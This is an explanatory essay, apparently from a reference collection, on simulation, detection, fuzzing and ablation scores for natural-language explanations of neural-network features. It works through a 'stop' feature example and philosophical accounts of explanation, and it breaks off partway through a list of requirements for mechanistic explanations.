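# Simulatability as a criterion for explaining neural network features

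## What a feature explanation is and how it is scored

Simulatability is the degree to which a person or program can predict something from an explanation of it. The idea is important in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Researchers explain an internal part of a language model with a short text, such as "farming and agriculture". To check the text, they usually give it to a reader, now almost always a second language model, and measure how well the reader predicts when the part becomes active. Good predictions result in a high score, which researchers commonly treat as the mark of a good explanation.

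Researchers want to look inside models partly for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023) points out that a model's outputs may not reveal whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception. But a model has a very large number of parts, and someone has to explain what each one responds to.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, its internal state, and revises that list layer by layer until the last layer turns it into probabilities for the next token. The smallest units in this computation are neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and passes it through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is a single number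 called the neuron's activation on that token, which is at or near zero when the neuron is inactive.

A feature is a unit of a neural network, or a direction in the space of its internal states, that researchers treat as one item to explain. Explaining a network neuron by neuron works poorly because most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they activate in several unrelated kinds of context. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the hypothesis behind much of the later work, which is that the concepts a person would recognise correspond to combinations of neurons. Such a combination is a direction, and its activation at a given token is how far the internal state reaches along that direction.

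To find candidate features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a small network, separate from the language model, that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Write x for the internal state at one token. In the basic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) set out in *SAEBench*, an encoder computes

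h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

and a decoder rebuilds the state as

x̂ = W_D h + b_D.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of h is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises high total feature activation, and λ sets the balance between them.

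Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million features on the internal states of GPT-4. Only a small fraction of a dictionary's features are active at once. In the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 were active on a token. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) points out that nobody knows what the "true features" of a language model are, so the features an SAE finds are only candidates. They also come without labels, and with millions of them, a language model has to do the labelling.

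Researchers can also interfere with a feature while the model runs. In ablation, they remove the feature's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, and look at what changes. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, take a profession classifier that has learned to use gender as a shortcut, zero a small number of gender-related features, and check whether it then classifies professions more accurately. In steering, researchers add the feature's direction to the model's internal state at a chosen strength and look at how its behaviour changes.

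### Predicting a model and predicting a feature

Simulatability has an older sense, which concerns predicting the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses the word this way and credits 2020 work by Hase and Bansal. Hong and Roth had a language model answer a question about a passage, and paired the answer with an explanation of it. A predictor, also a language model, then guessed how the answering model would respond to a different question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The gain in accuracy measures the explanation's simulatability. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, the answering model's own step-by-step reasoning raised the share of exact matches by 18 to 24 percentage points. A sentence naming the single most influential token made almost no difference.

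A reader uses a feature's explanation to predict its activation at one place inside the network, which isn't visible in the model's output. The standard score doesn't compare these predictions with ones made without an explanation, because a reader without one would have no basis for predicting. Researchers who want a baseline give the reader a randomly chosen explanation. Someone might predict every activation of a feature and still have no idea what the model will write next, because the feature has little influence on the output or influences it in a way the explanation leaves out.

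### The procedure of Bills and colleagues

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the standard way to score feature explanations in the research paper behind OpenAI's announcement, which has the same title. They worked on neurons, and others later applied the procedure to SAE features with little change. It involves three models: the subject, whose neurons or features are being explained, an explainer and a simulator. The subject was GPT-2 XL, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarize the steps in *Automated Interpretability*.

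1. Run tens of thousands of short text excerpts through the subject and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show the explainer some of the excerpts on which the neuron was most active, with each token's activation beside it, and have it write a short description of what the neuron responds to. Bills and colleagues found that strongly activating excerpts made for better explanations than random ones.
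3. Give the simulator the description and some text, without the activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. This number is the simulation score.

The correlation is Pearson's. If aᵢ is the true activation on token i, sᵢ the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages over the text, then

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²].

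The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for predictions that have no linear relation to the true activations. Multiplying all the predictions by ten, or adding five to each, leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to predict the pattern of highs and lows but not the neuron's scale. The square of r is the share of the variation in the true activations that the predictions capture after being scaled and shifted to fit as well as possible. A score of 0.8 therefore leaves 36% of the variation unexplained.

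The score depends heavily on which text is used in steps 3 and 4. Neurons activate rarely, and SAE features even more rarely. Paulo and colleagues estimate that an SAE feature activates in less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts. At that rate, a random sample of a thousand passages would most likely contain no activations. Because activations are so rare, Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts with very high activations. This "top-and-random" scheme became customary.

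OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons, but only just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and the company said that the vast majority scored poorly. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that a short text would fit, alternating between writing an explanation for a direction and adjusting the direction to better match the simulated activations. In one layer, these directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Because the directions were selected for their scores, the gap is weak evidence that they matter to the network, but it did suggest that the neurons' low scores were partly due to using neurons as the unit of explanation.

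They checked the score in two ways. Human judges preferred the explanations that scored higher, which is evidence against the worry that GPT-4 was writing explanations that it could use but people could not. The correlation also agreed reasonably well with the results of a test that needs more computation, in which the simulated activations replace the real ones inside the network.

### A feature for "stop"

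The best example of how the scoring works also comes from this project. Leo Gao, a project member, found a neuron that responds to the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", and noticed that explanations of such neurons tended to be too broad. EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, later used a variant of this example, a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't".

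Suppose the test text is "don't stop, won't stop, at the bus stop we wait". Count each word as one token and ignore the commas, and let the feature's activation be 1 where it fires and 0 elsewhere. Two imperfect explanations suggest themselves, one too broad and one too narrow. A simulator that follows them faithfully produces these predictions:

| | don't | stop | won't | stop | at | the | bus | stop | we | wait |
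|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "the word *stop*" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For working by hand it helps to multiply the top and bottom of the formula by the number of tokens, n, which turns it into

r = (n·Σas − Σa·Σs) / √[(n·Σa² − (Σa)²) · (n·Σs² − (Σs)²)].

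The feature fires twice, and the broad explanation leads to three predicted firings, two of which match the actual ones. So the numerator is 10·2 − 2·3 = 14, the denominator is √[(20 − 4)(30 − 9)] = √336, and the score is 14/√336, or about 0.76. The narrow explanation's score is 8/√144, or about 0.67.

Both explanations are wrong, but they make different kinds of error, which recall and precision measure separately. Recall is the share of actual firings that the reader predicts, and precision is the share of predicted firings that happen. "The word *stop*" has full recall but a precision of two thirds, while "*stop* after *don't*" has full precision but a recall of one half.

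If "bus stop" is changed to "bus depot", the feature behaves exactly as before, and the narrow explanation still scores 0.67. But the broad explanation's score rises to 1.0, because the third "stop" was the only place where it led to a wrong prediction. The broad explanation is still wrong, but because the sample changed, it now scores the same as the correct one, "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*". Excerpts chosen because the feature fires strongly in them will be full of "don't stop", and excerpts drawn at random will seldom contain "stop" at all, so a mixture of the two can easily resemble the bus-depot case. EleutherAI made this criticism in 2024, calling simulation scoring biased toward recall.

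### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation also takes a lot of work, because the reader must go through the text token by token. Paulo and colleagues proposed treating an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier of whether a feature is active in a given context. They argue that this loses little information. An SAE feature is zero nearly everywhere, so its activation varies mostly in whether it fires rather than in how strongly.

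In detection, the reader sees the explanation and a set of whole passages, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, certain tokens in each passage are marked, and the reader judges whether they are the ones the explanation describes. In the passage "please don't stop the music", the correct answer is yes if "stop" is marked and no if "music" is marked. Detection therefore tests whether the explanation identifies the right kind of context, and fuzzing tests whether it identifies the right token. Paulo and colleagues observe that an explanation that names the token but misses the context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, and "the word *stop*" is such an explanation.

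EleutherAI's early version of detection used fifty passages in which the feature fires, spread evenly over ten bands of activation strength, and twenty in which it does not. On such a set a reader who always said yes would be right 71% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two groups:

balanced accuracy = ½ (TP/P + TN/N).

Balanced accuracy is ½(TP/P + TN/N), where P is the number of cases whose right answer is yes, TP is the number of those the reader got right, and N and TN are the same counts for no. Always answering yes scores ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as coin-flipping does on average. For the "stop" feature, suppose there are 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it doesn't, and 20 of the silent ones contain "bus stop" or "full stop". A reader relying on the explanation "the word *stop*" gets all the firing passages and 80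 of the silent ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.9. If none of the silent passages contains the word, the score is 1.0. Yes-or-no tests count false alarms more directly than correlation does, but whoever builds the test still has to include passages where the explanation wrongly predicts a firing.

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the reader costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation and $18,700 for the plain token-by-token form. They also had people rate 81 explanations against sample contexts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so detection and fuzzing agree with human opinion about as well as simulation does.

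All three tests are in current use. EleutherAI maintains delphi, an open-source library whose documentation, *Automated Interpretability*, lists detection, fuzzing and an adapted copy of OpenAI's simulator among its scorers. The library can also search for hard negatives, which are passages similar in meaning to the activating ones but in which the feature does not fire. Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up language model features, hosts explanations written with an adapted version of OpenAI's 2023 method. Its fuzzing score, *eleuther_fuzz*, is the balanced accuracy over 100 contexts in which the feature fires and 100 in which it does not fire and random tokens are marked.

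SAEBench, which Chanin calls the de facto standard suite for evaluating SAEs, includes a form of detection. For each of 1,000 features, a language model writes an explanation and then uses it to judge which of 14 passages activate the feature. Two passages have the highest activations, two are sampled in proportion to activation strength, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these judgements. Random passages hardly ever activate a sparse feature, so answering "no" for all 14 would already score about 0.71, compared with the 0.84 that Chanin reports for one widely used SAE. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, still use simulation, detection and fuzzing as three of their four metrics, though they find that the scores vary considerably with the choice of text and explainer.

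These scores measure how good a description is, but researchers often treat them as measures of the feature itself. This is doubtful when the score is low, because the explainer may have described a regular feature badly, or people may recognise the pattern but be unable to describe it briefly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that can be stated in a few words. They showed people five passages without any description of the feature, which fired in four of them but not in the fifth, the intruder. People identified the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

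### What the score leaves open

The 2023 method describes a neuron's activation only as a function of the input text, a limit OpenAI acknowledged from the start. A high score therefore doesn't show what mechanism produces the activation or how the activation affects later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might signal to later layers that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "full stops" predicts the activations equally well in either case.

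*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, distinguishes two readings of such a label. The observational reading is that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept. The interventional reading is that the neuron causally carries the concept, so changing the neuron changes what the model does with the concept. Simulation, detection and fuzzing provide evidence about the observational reading. People who want to edit a model or check whether it is safe may need the interventional one.

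The correct label for the "stop" feature, "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*", scores 1.0 on any text in which the feature fires, however many times the text mentions bus stops. Does that label explain the feature, and what is it good enough for?

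## The predictive view: an explanation is as good as its predictions

On the predictive view, the correct label for the "stop" feature explains it, because anyone with the label can predict where the feature will fire. This idea is older than neural networks, and its best-known statement comes from the philosophy of science.

### Hempel and the symmetry of explanation and prediction

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, retell a standard example, in which an oar looks bent to someone in a boat. The laws of refraction, together with the facts that the oar is straight and partly under water, imply that it will look bent. Hempel later added a version for statistical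 laws, which make the event highly probable instead of certain.

A feature's label can play the part of a law:

- Law: the feature fires on "stop" when "don't" or "won't" comes just before it, and nowhere else.
- Condition: in this passage, "stop" comes just after "won't".
- Conclusion: the feature fires on this "stop".

Going through these steps before running the model is prediction, and going through them afterwards is explanation. Hempel and Oppenheim held that the two have the same logical form and differ only in whether the outcome is already known, a claim philosophers call the symmetry thesis.

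In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel divided the thesis into two claims: that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He defended the first and left the second open. Small white spots inside the cheeks are an early sign of measles, so a doctor can predict the rash from them, but the spots don't seem to explain the rash. Treating a high simulation score as sufficient for a good explanation requires the second claim. Later critics attacked that claim with cases such as a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but doesn't explain it.

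Hempel's account is also stricter than the simulation test because, as Mattioli and colleagues note, it requires the premises of an explanation to be true. The label "the word *stop*" is false of the feature, yet it scores 1.0 in the simulation test on a text with no bus stops in it. Hempel also treated explanation as a relation between statements, like a mathematical proof, that doesn't depend on anyone understanding it. The simulation test needs a reader, who may reason badly or know things the explanation doesn't mention.

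### The case for simulatability

Machine learning researchers turned to prediction because they had no agreed way to tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton complained that people called models interpretable without settling what the word meant. He gave simulatability as one definite but demanding meaning, which requires that a person can step through the model's entire computation in a reasonable time. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim wanted a better test than whether an explanation looked right to researchers. One test they proposed was to give people an explanation and an input and have them predict the model's output.

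The main advantage of such a test is that it catches explanations that sound convincing and fit the twenty excerpts they were written for, but fail on the twenty-first. Hong and Roth give some evidence that fluent prose alone doesn't do much to raise prediction scores. When they used a fixed template to name the sentence that most influenced a model's answer, the predictor's exact matches rose by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. When a language model turned the selected evidence into more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. Justifications that the models wrote after answering added 3 to 4 points.

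Prediction also produces a score, which is how OpenAI could show that its own method worked poorly on larger models. Scores let researchers compare two labels for one feature, or two methods over thousands of features, without arguing about taste. The procedure needs no human time, so it can cover more features than any team of people could read. At the price that Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection, scoring one explanation for each of the 16 million features in the GPT-4 dictionary would cost about $94,000.

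As an argument for the criterion itself, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. To explain when a feature activates is to state a regularity that links text to activation.
2. A real regularity also holds in passages that played no part in writing the explanation, so a good explanation yields correct predictions about them.
3. If a reader with nothing else to go on predicts those activations correctly, the explanation must have supplied the regularity.
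4. There is nothing further that an explanation of a feature has to supply.

Therefore, an explanation of a feature is good to the extent that a reader can predict the feature's activations from it.

The third premise needs a control, because readers always have other information to base their predictions on. Hong and Roth gave their predictor one model's step-by-step reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Reasoning from Llama 3 8B raised exact matches by 24 points for Llama itself and by 18 points on average for the other models. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question, which would help predict any competent model's answers. For features, comparing an explanation's score with that of a randomly chosen explanation partly corrects for this.

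Proponents of the rival views reject the fourth premise. Mechanists hold that an explanation must also identify what causes the activation and what the activation does. Unificationists want an explanation to connect many facts using few patterns, and pragmatists say that what it must supply depends on who is asking and why.

Someone might object that a label lacks something an explanation needs besides accurate predictions. A defender of the premise can reply that if this ingredient makes no difference to anything we could predict, it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a label has it, and if it does make a difference, we can add the relevant predictions to the test. I find the second half of this reply more convincing, and the best version of the predictive view relies on it.

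### Ablation scoring

Correlation treats a feature as if it were cut off from the rest of the network. Ablation scoring, the costlier test that Bills and colleagues used to check it, makes the predictions do the neuron's job. Atkinson and Feucht set out the procedure:

1. Run the subject model on a text and record its probabilities for the next token at each position.
2. Run it again with the neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure how far the output probabilities move.
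3. Run it a third time with the neuron fixed at its mean activation, and measure the same thing.
4. Compare the two changes.

The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Write m(x) for the model's output on text x, s(x) for the simulated activations and μ for the mean activation. Averaging over texts and token positions, the score is

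1 − E[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)), m(x))] / E[JSD(m(x, n = μ), m(x))],

where n = s(x) means that the simulated values replace the neuron's own. If fixing the neuron at its mean moves the output by 0.010 on average and the simulated values move it by 0.004, the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Perfect predictions score 1, predictions no better than the mean score 0, and worse ones score below 0.

Correlation may agree reasonably well with this test, but a proxy can rank explanations correctly and still score all of them too high. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports that Bills and colleagues found ablation scores very close to 0 for most explanations on random text.

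Oikarinen and Weng found much the same in ResNet-50, an image classifier. Their method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of a few concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". A separate vision model then predicts the neuron's activations by estimating how likely each concept is to appear in an image. On 10,000 held-out images, their best explanations had an average correlation of 0.38 but an average ablation score of only 0.07. Three earlier methods scored about 0.02 or less on ablation. Across all the methods, the ablation score rose roughly with the square of the correlation.

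A rough calculation shows why. Let σ² be the variance of the true activations. Fixing the neuron at its mean leaves an average squared error of σ², while optimally scaled predictions with correlation r leave σ²(1 − r²). For small changes, JSD grows in proportion to the squared error, so the ablation score should be about 1 − (1 − r²) = r². Oikarinen and Weng instead measured the absolute change in the classifier's loss, which for small changes grows in proportion to the error itself. That gives a score of about 1 − √(1 − r²), or 0.07 when r is 0.38, in line with their result. Even a correlation of 0.8 would give an ablation score of only about 0.64 using JSD and 0.4 using the change in loss.

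Errors of the same size often do different amounts of damage depending on where they occur, but this calculation treats them as equal. Suppose the "stop" feature makes the word "believing" more likely to come next. The label "the word *stop*" wrongly predicts a firing at "bus stop", and inserting that firing might make the model more likely to write "bus stop believing". If the feature has no effect on later layers in that context, the same mistake does no harm. Correlation penalises the mistake equally in both cases, but ablation scoring does so only when it affects the output.

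Ablation scoring therefore partly answers the objection that simulation leaves out the rest of the network. Ablation results also give a reason to test explanations over the whole range of activations. When Oikarinen and Weng set each ResNet-50 neuron to zero in turn, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect on the classifier's accuracy and loss. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. These figures may not hold for SAE features, which activate much more rarely than these neurons, but the same test can be run on them.

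An explanation can still score 1 on this test without describing what the neuron does, because the output is unchanged whenever the simulated activations match the true ones. The label "full stops" would score 1 for OpenAI's example neuron whether the neuron signals a coming capital letter or counts sentences, because the intact later layers supply the information about effects that the label leaves out. The score also doesn't show how the earlier layers produce the activation, since the simulator may compute the same numbers in a completely different way.

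### Explainers built to predict

Researchers can search for explanations that predict well. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its explanations after seeing the activations. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around this kind of revision. GPT-5 reads the ten excerpts that most strongly activate an SAE feature and proposes several hypotheses. It then writes new text to test each one, checks how strongly the feature responds, and accepts, rejects or refines the hypothesis. A final step combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation, which can list several unrelated triggers.

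Han and colleagues measured predictive accuracy by correlation on held-out excerpts, much as Bills and colleagues did. They also measured generative accuracy. A language model writes sentences from the explanation alone, and a sentence succeeds if it drives the feature above half of the highest activation in the original ten excerpts. The comparison was with explanations that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass by Neuronpedia's method. Averaged over four layers in each of three open models, the results were:

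| | Single pass | SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy (correlation) | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Generative accuracy (share of sentences) | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The experiment covered only ten features per layer, 120 in all, so the averages are uncertain. SAGE also had an advantage on the generative test, because it revises its explanations by writing text and checking whether the feature responds. Still, the single-pass explanations predicted activations fairly well on existing text, but 70% of the sentences written from them failed to trigger the feature.

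For one feature, for example, the single-pass explanation was "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but SAGE's tests with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, so it narrowed the description to "can't". Generative accuracy is a form of precision, measured on text written to fit the explanation. It exposes labels that are too broad, such as "the word *stop*", but not labels that are too narrow. Sentences written from "*stop* after *don't*" would all trigger the "stop" feature, so the test would not show that "won't stop" also triggers it. An explanation needs to do well on both measures.

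Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to do without the search. They trained language models to describe a feature directly from its direction. The direction goes into the explainer in the place where a word's numerical representation would normally go, and the explainer learns to produce the feature's existing Neuronpedia label. The features came from Llama 3.1 8B, and the explainers included a copy of that model as well as other models. On 1,550 features that they had kept out of training, the average simulation scores, multiplied by 100, were:

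| Source of the explanation | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain its own features | 45.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on the same task | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training, best of five attempts | 36.4 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 |
| The existing Neuronpedia labels | 43.3 |

The trained model's descriptions scored slightly higher than the kind of labels it had learned from, which Li and colleagues attribute to noise in those labels. Researchers could find that some of the new descriptions were better because they judged them by their predictions, not only by their similarity to the old labels. The model reached 80% of its final simulation score with just 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the full training set.

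A correlation of 0.45 still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in activations. It isn't comparable with SAGE's 0.71, because the two projects used different features, texts and simulators. Li and colleagues' simulator was trained on Neuronpedia labels, so it may favour descriptions written in the same style.

### Predicting interventions

The best reply to critics of the predictive view is to add interventions to the test. A reader would have to predict both when a feature activates and what happens when researchers remove or strengthen it. If researchers activated OpenAI's full-stop neuron in the middle of a sentence, the label "active on full stops" would give the reader no basis for predicting the result. The reader could make a prediction from "active on full stops, and makes a capital letter more likely next" or from "active on full stops, and adds one to a count of sentences".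 These two labels imply the same activations but different effects, so the extended test can distinguish between them.

SAGE's generative test doesn't go this far, because it changes only the input text. Han and colleagues describe it as a test of causal validity, and it can show that a certain kind of text makes the feature fire, but it doesn't show what effect the firing has.

Li and colleagues show that predictions about the effects of internal changes can be scored. They gave Qwen3 8B prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. They then trained models to predict the outcome. A trained copy of Qwen3 8B predicted the whole outcome correctly 64% of the time, compared with 54% for a trained Llama 3.1 8B and 5% for Qwen3 8B without this training.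 These changes affected whole internal states over several layers, so the results don't show how well anyone could predict the effect of changing a single SAE feature.

A model trained to predict the outcome of each intervention poses a difficulty for the predictive view, because it gives no general description from which a reader could work out those outcomes. If accurate prediction were all that mattered, a perfect version of this model would leave nothing to explain, even if nobody knew why any of its answers were right. A defender of the view can require a short text that lets a separate reader make the predictions, as in the original test. But then the text has to describe what the feature does to the output, at least in enough detail to cover the interventions in the test.

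Adding interventions therefore keeps prediction as a test of explanations but drops the claim that predicting activations is enough. The revised criterion includes much of what the mechanistic view already required. People who hold the two views can still disagree about a text that predicts the result of every intervention on a feature without describing the steps in between.

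## The mechanistic view: an explanation must say what produces the activation and what it does

On the mechanistic view, explaining an activation means identifying what in the network produces it and what it changes further on. A text that leaves out these steps is incomplete, however well it predicts. The view grew out of cases that were a problem for Hempel's account because a prediction followed from true laws but explained nothing.

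### The flagpole and the barometer

When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a shadow 10/tan 30°, or about 17.3 metres, long. The same equation gives the pole's height from the length of the shadow. Both derivations use a true law and true conditions, so Hempel's account treats both as explanations. But the height of the pole explains the length of the shadow, not the other way round. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, list this symmetry among the defects that led philosophers to look for other accounts.

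The barometer's reading falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so holding the needle still wouldn't prevent the storm.

James Woodward's *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* examines the theory that Wesley Salmon set out in *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). Salmon held that an explanation of an event has to show how the event fits into the world's causal network, which consists of processes and the interactions between them. A moving ball is a causal process, because a scratch on the ball travels with it. The ball's moving shadow isn't one, because a distortion of the shadow at one spot disappears when the shadow moves on. An interaction happens when two processes meet and change each other, as colliding balls do.

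In Salmon's account, researchers first collect statistical correlations and then describe the processes responsible for them, and only the description explains. A simulation score belongs to the first step because it measures how closely a kind of text and an activation go together. That correlation is evidence of a causal connection, but it still needs an explanation.

Woodward's own theory is easier to apply to neural networks, because researchers can change a single number in a network and run it again. Roughly, Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) holds that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention changes C and can affect E only through C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) summarises what an explanation needs on this view: a generalisation E = f(C) that holds under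 interventions, the actual value of C, and answers to questions about what E would have been if C had been different. Such generalisations usually have limits. Hooke's law, for example, gives a spring's force over a range of extensions but fails when the spring is stretched too far.

By this standard, a feature label can be a modest causal explanation, because text causes activations. Suppose a feature responds to the word "hereby", which appears in nearly every contract passage in the available text and in hardly any other passage. The label "contracts" will do well on detection. But if researchers delete "hereby" from a contract, the feature stops firing, which the label "the word *hereby*" predicts and "contracts" does not. That label still describes only how changes to the text affect the feature, not what happens inside the network.

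Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, wants more than this. Craver's main example is an equation that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell:

I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l).

I is the total current across the cell's membrane and V is the change in voltage. The variables n, m and h determine how easily potassium and sodium ions pass through. The equation predicts the pulse's shape, speed and threshold, among other things, but Hodgkin and Huxley denied that it explained the pulse. They had chosen the powers of n, m and h to fit their measurements, and thought that equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the results equally well. According to Craver, the explanation came later, when researchers found the proteins in the membrane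 that open and close to let ions through.

Craver insists on mechanisms because an explanation that shows why a regularity holds also shows when it will break down. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli gave seven chimpanzees a clear tube with a peanut and a trap in it. Three of them learned to push the peanut out with a stick without losing it in the trap, apparently by always inserting the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. They had not learned why this rule worked, so they kept following it when Povinelli turned the tube over and the trap could no longer catch anything.

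### Two features that fire together

The barometer problem can also arise inside a network. Let A and B be two features with directions d_A and d_B. Suppose that both fire on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", always with the same activation a. A neuron in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the internal state, with weights w, so it receives

a(w·d_A) + a(w·d_B)

from the pair. Now let w·d_A be 2 and w·d_B be 0, and suppose that no other part of the later layers responds to B either. The network then reads A and ignores B.

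The explanation "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" scores 1.0 for both features. A different test text wouldn't distinguish them, because A and B have the same activations on every text, but ablation does. Setting A to zero removes 2a from the neuron's input, which might lower the probability of "believing" as the next word from 30% to 5%. Setting B to zero leaves the probability at 30%, so B's activation predicts "believing" without making it more likely.

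Ablation scoring, the test in which Bills and colleagues put simulated activations into the network, gives B an undefined score rather than a low one. Fixing B at its mean or replacing it with the simulator's predictions has no effect on the output, so the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers who want to know whether a feature matters should therefore look at the size of the ablation effect before taking the ratio.

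Researchers should also be careful when removing a feature has no effect, because the network may still use it. Suppose the later neuron responded only to the larger of A and B, and the two were equal. Removing either one alone would change nothing, since the other would supply the same value. Someone who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither, but removing both would change the neuron's response.

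### Encoding information and using it

A network encodes a piece of information if someone who knew its internal state could work out that information. Researchers often check this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the internal state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A probe could detect "don't stop" from B as easily as from A.

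In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate them. Applied to the two features, with "someone is refusing to stop" as the property, they give these results:

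| Condition | What must hold | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The activation correlates with the property strongly enough for a probe to work | yes | yes |
| Use | Removing the information makes the model worse at its task | yes | no |
| Misrepresentation | Inserting the activation where the property is absent makes the model respond as if it were present | yes | no |

For the last condition, researchers could switch A on at "bus stop" and see whether the model becomes more likely to continue with "believing". This test would add to the evidence from ablation. Removing part of an internal state can put the network in a condition that never occurred during training, so its performance may drop for reasons unrelated to the property. Such general damage is much less likely to produce the specific error the researchers predicted.

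The simulation score is evidence only about information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a confusion that can hide this limit, which is that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as positive sentiment. Philosophers call the internal item the vehicle and call what it stands for the content. A label such as "positive sentiment" describes a content. To show that a particular direction is its vehicle, researchers need evidence about what the rest of the network does with that direction.

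### Explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the computations it performs on its learned representations, and that interpretability researchers should try to recover it. Let E be an explanation in the form of an algorithm that, when run on an input, predicts an internal state sᵢ for each layer i. E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over a set of data D to the extent that sᵢ matches M's actual state xᵢ at each layer for inputs in D. Behavioural faithfulness is a weaker criterion that requires only that E and M produce the same outputs.

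They also set four requirements for calling an explanation mechanistic:

- It is model-level, which means that it concerns the network itself and not the surrounding software that chooses words or calls tools.
- It is ontic, which means that it refers to things that exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes but fails because there is no aether.
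- It is causal-mechanistic, which means that it follows the process from start to finish without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no steps.
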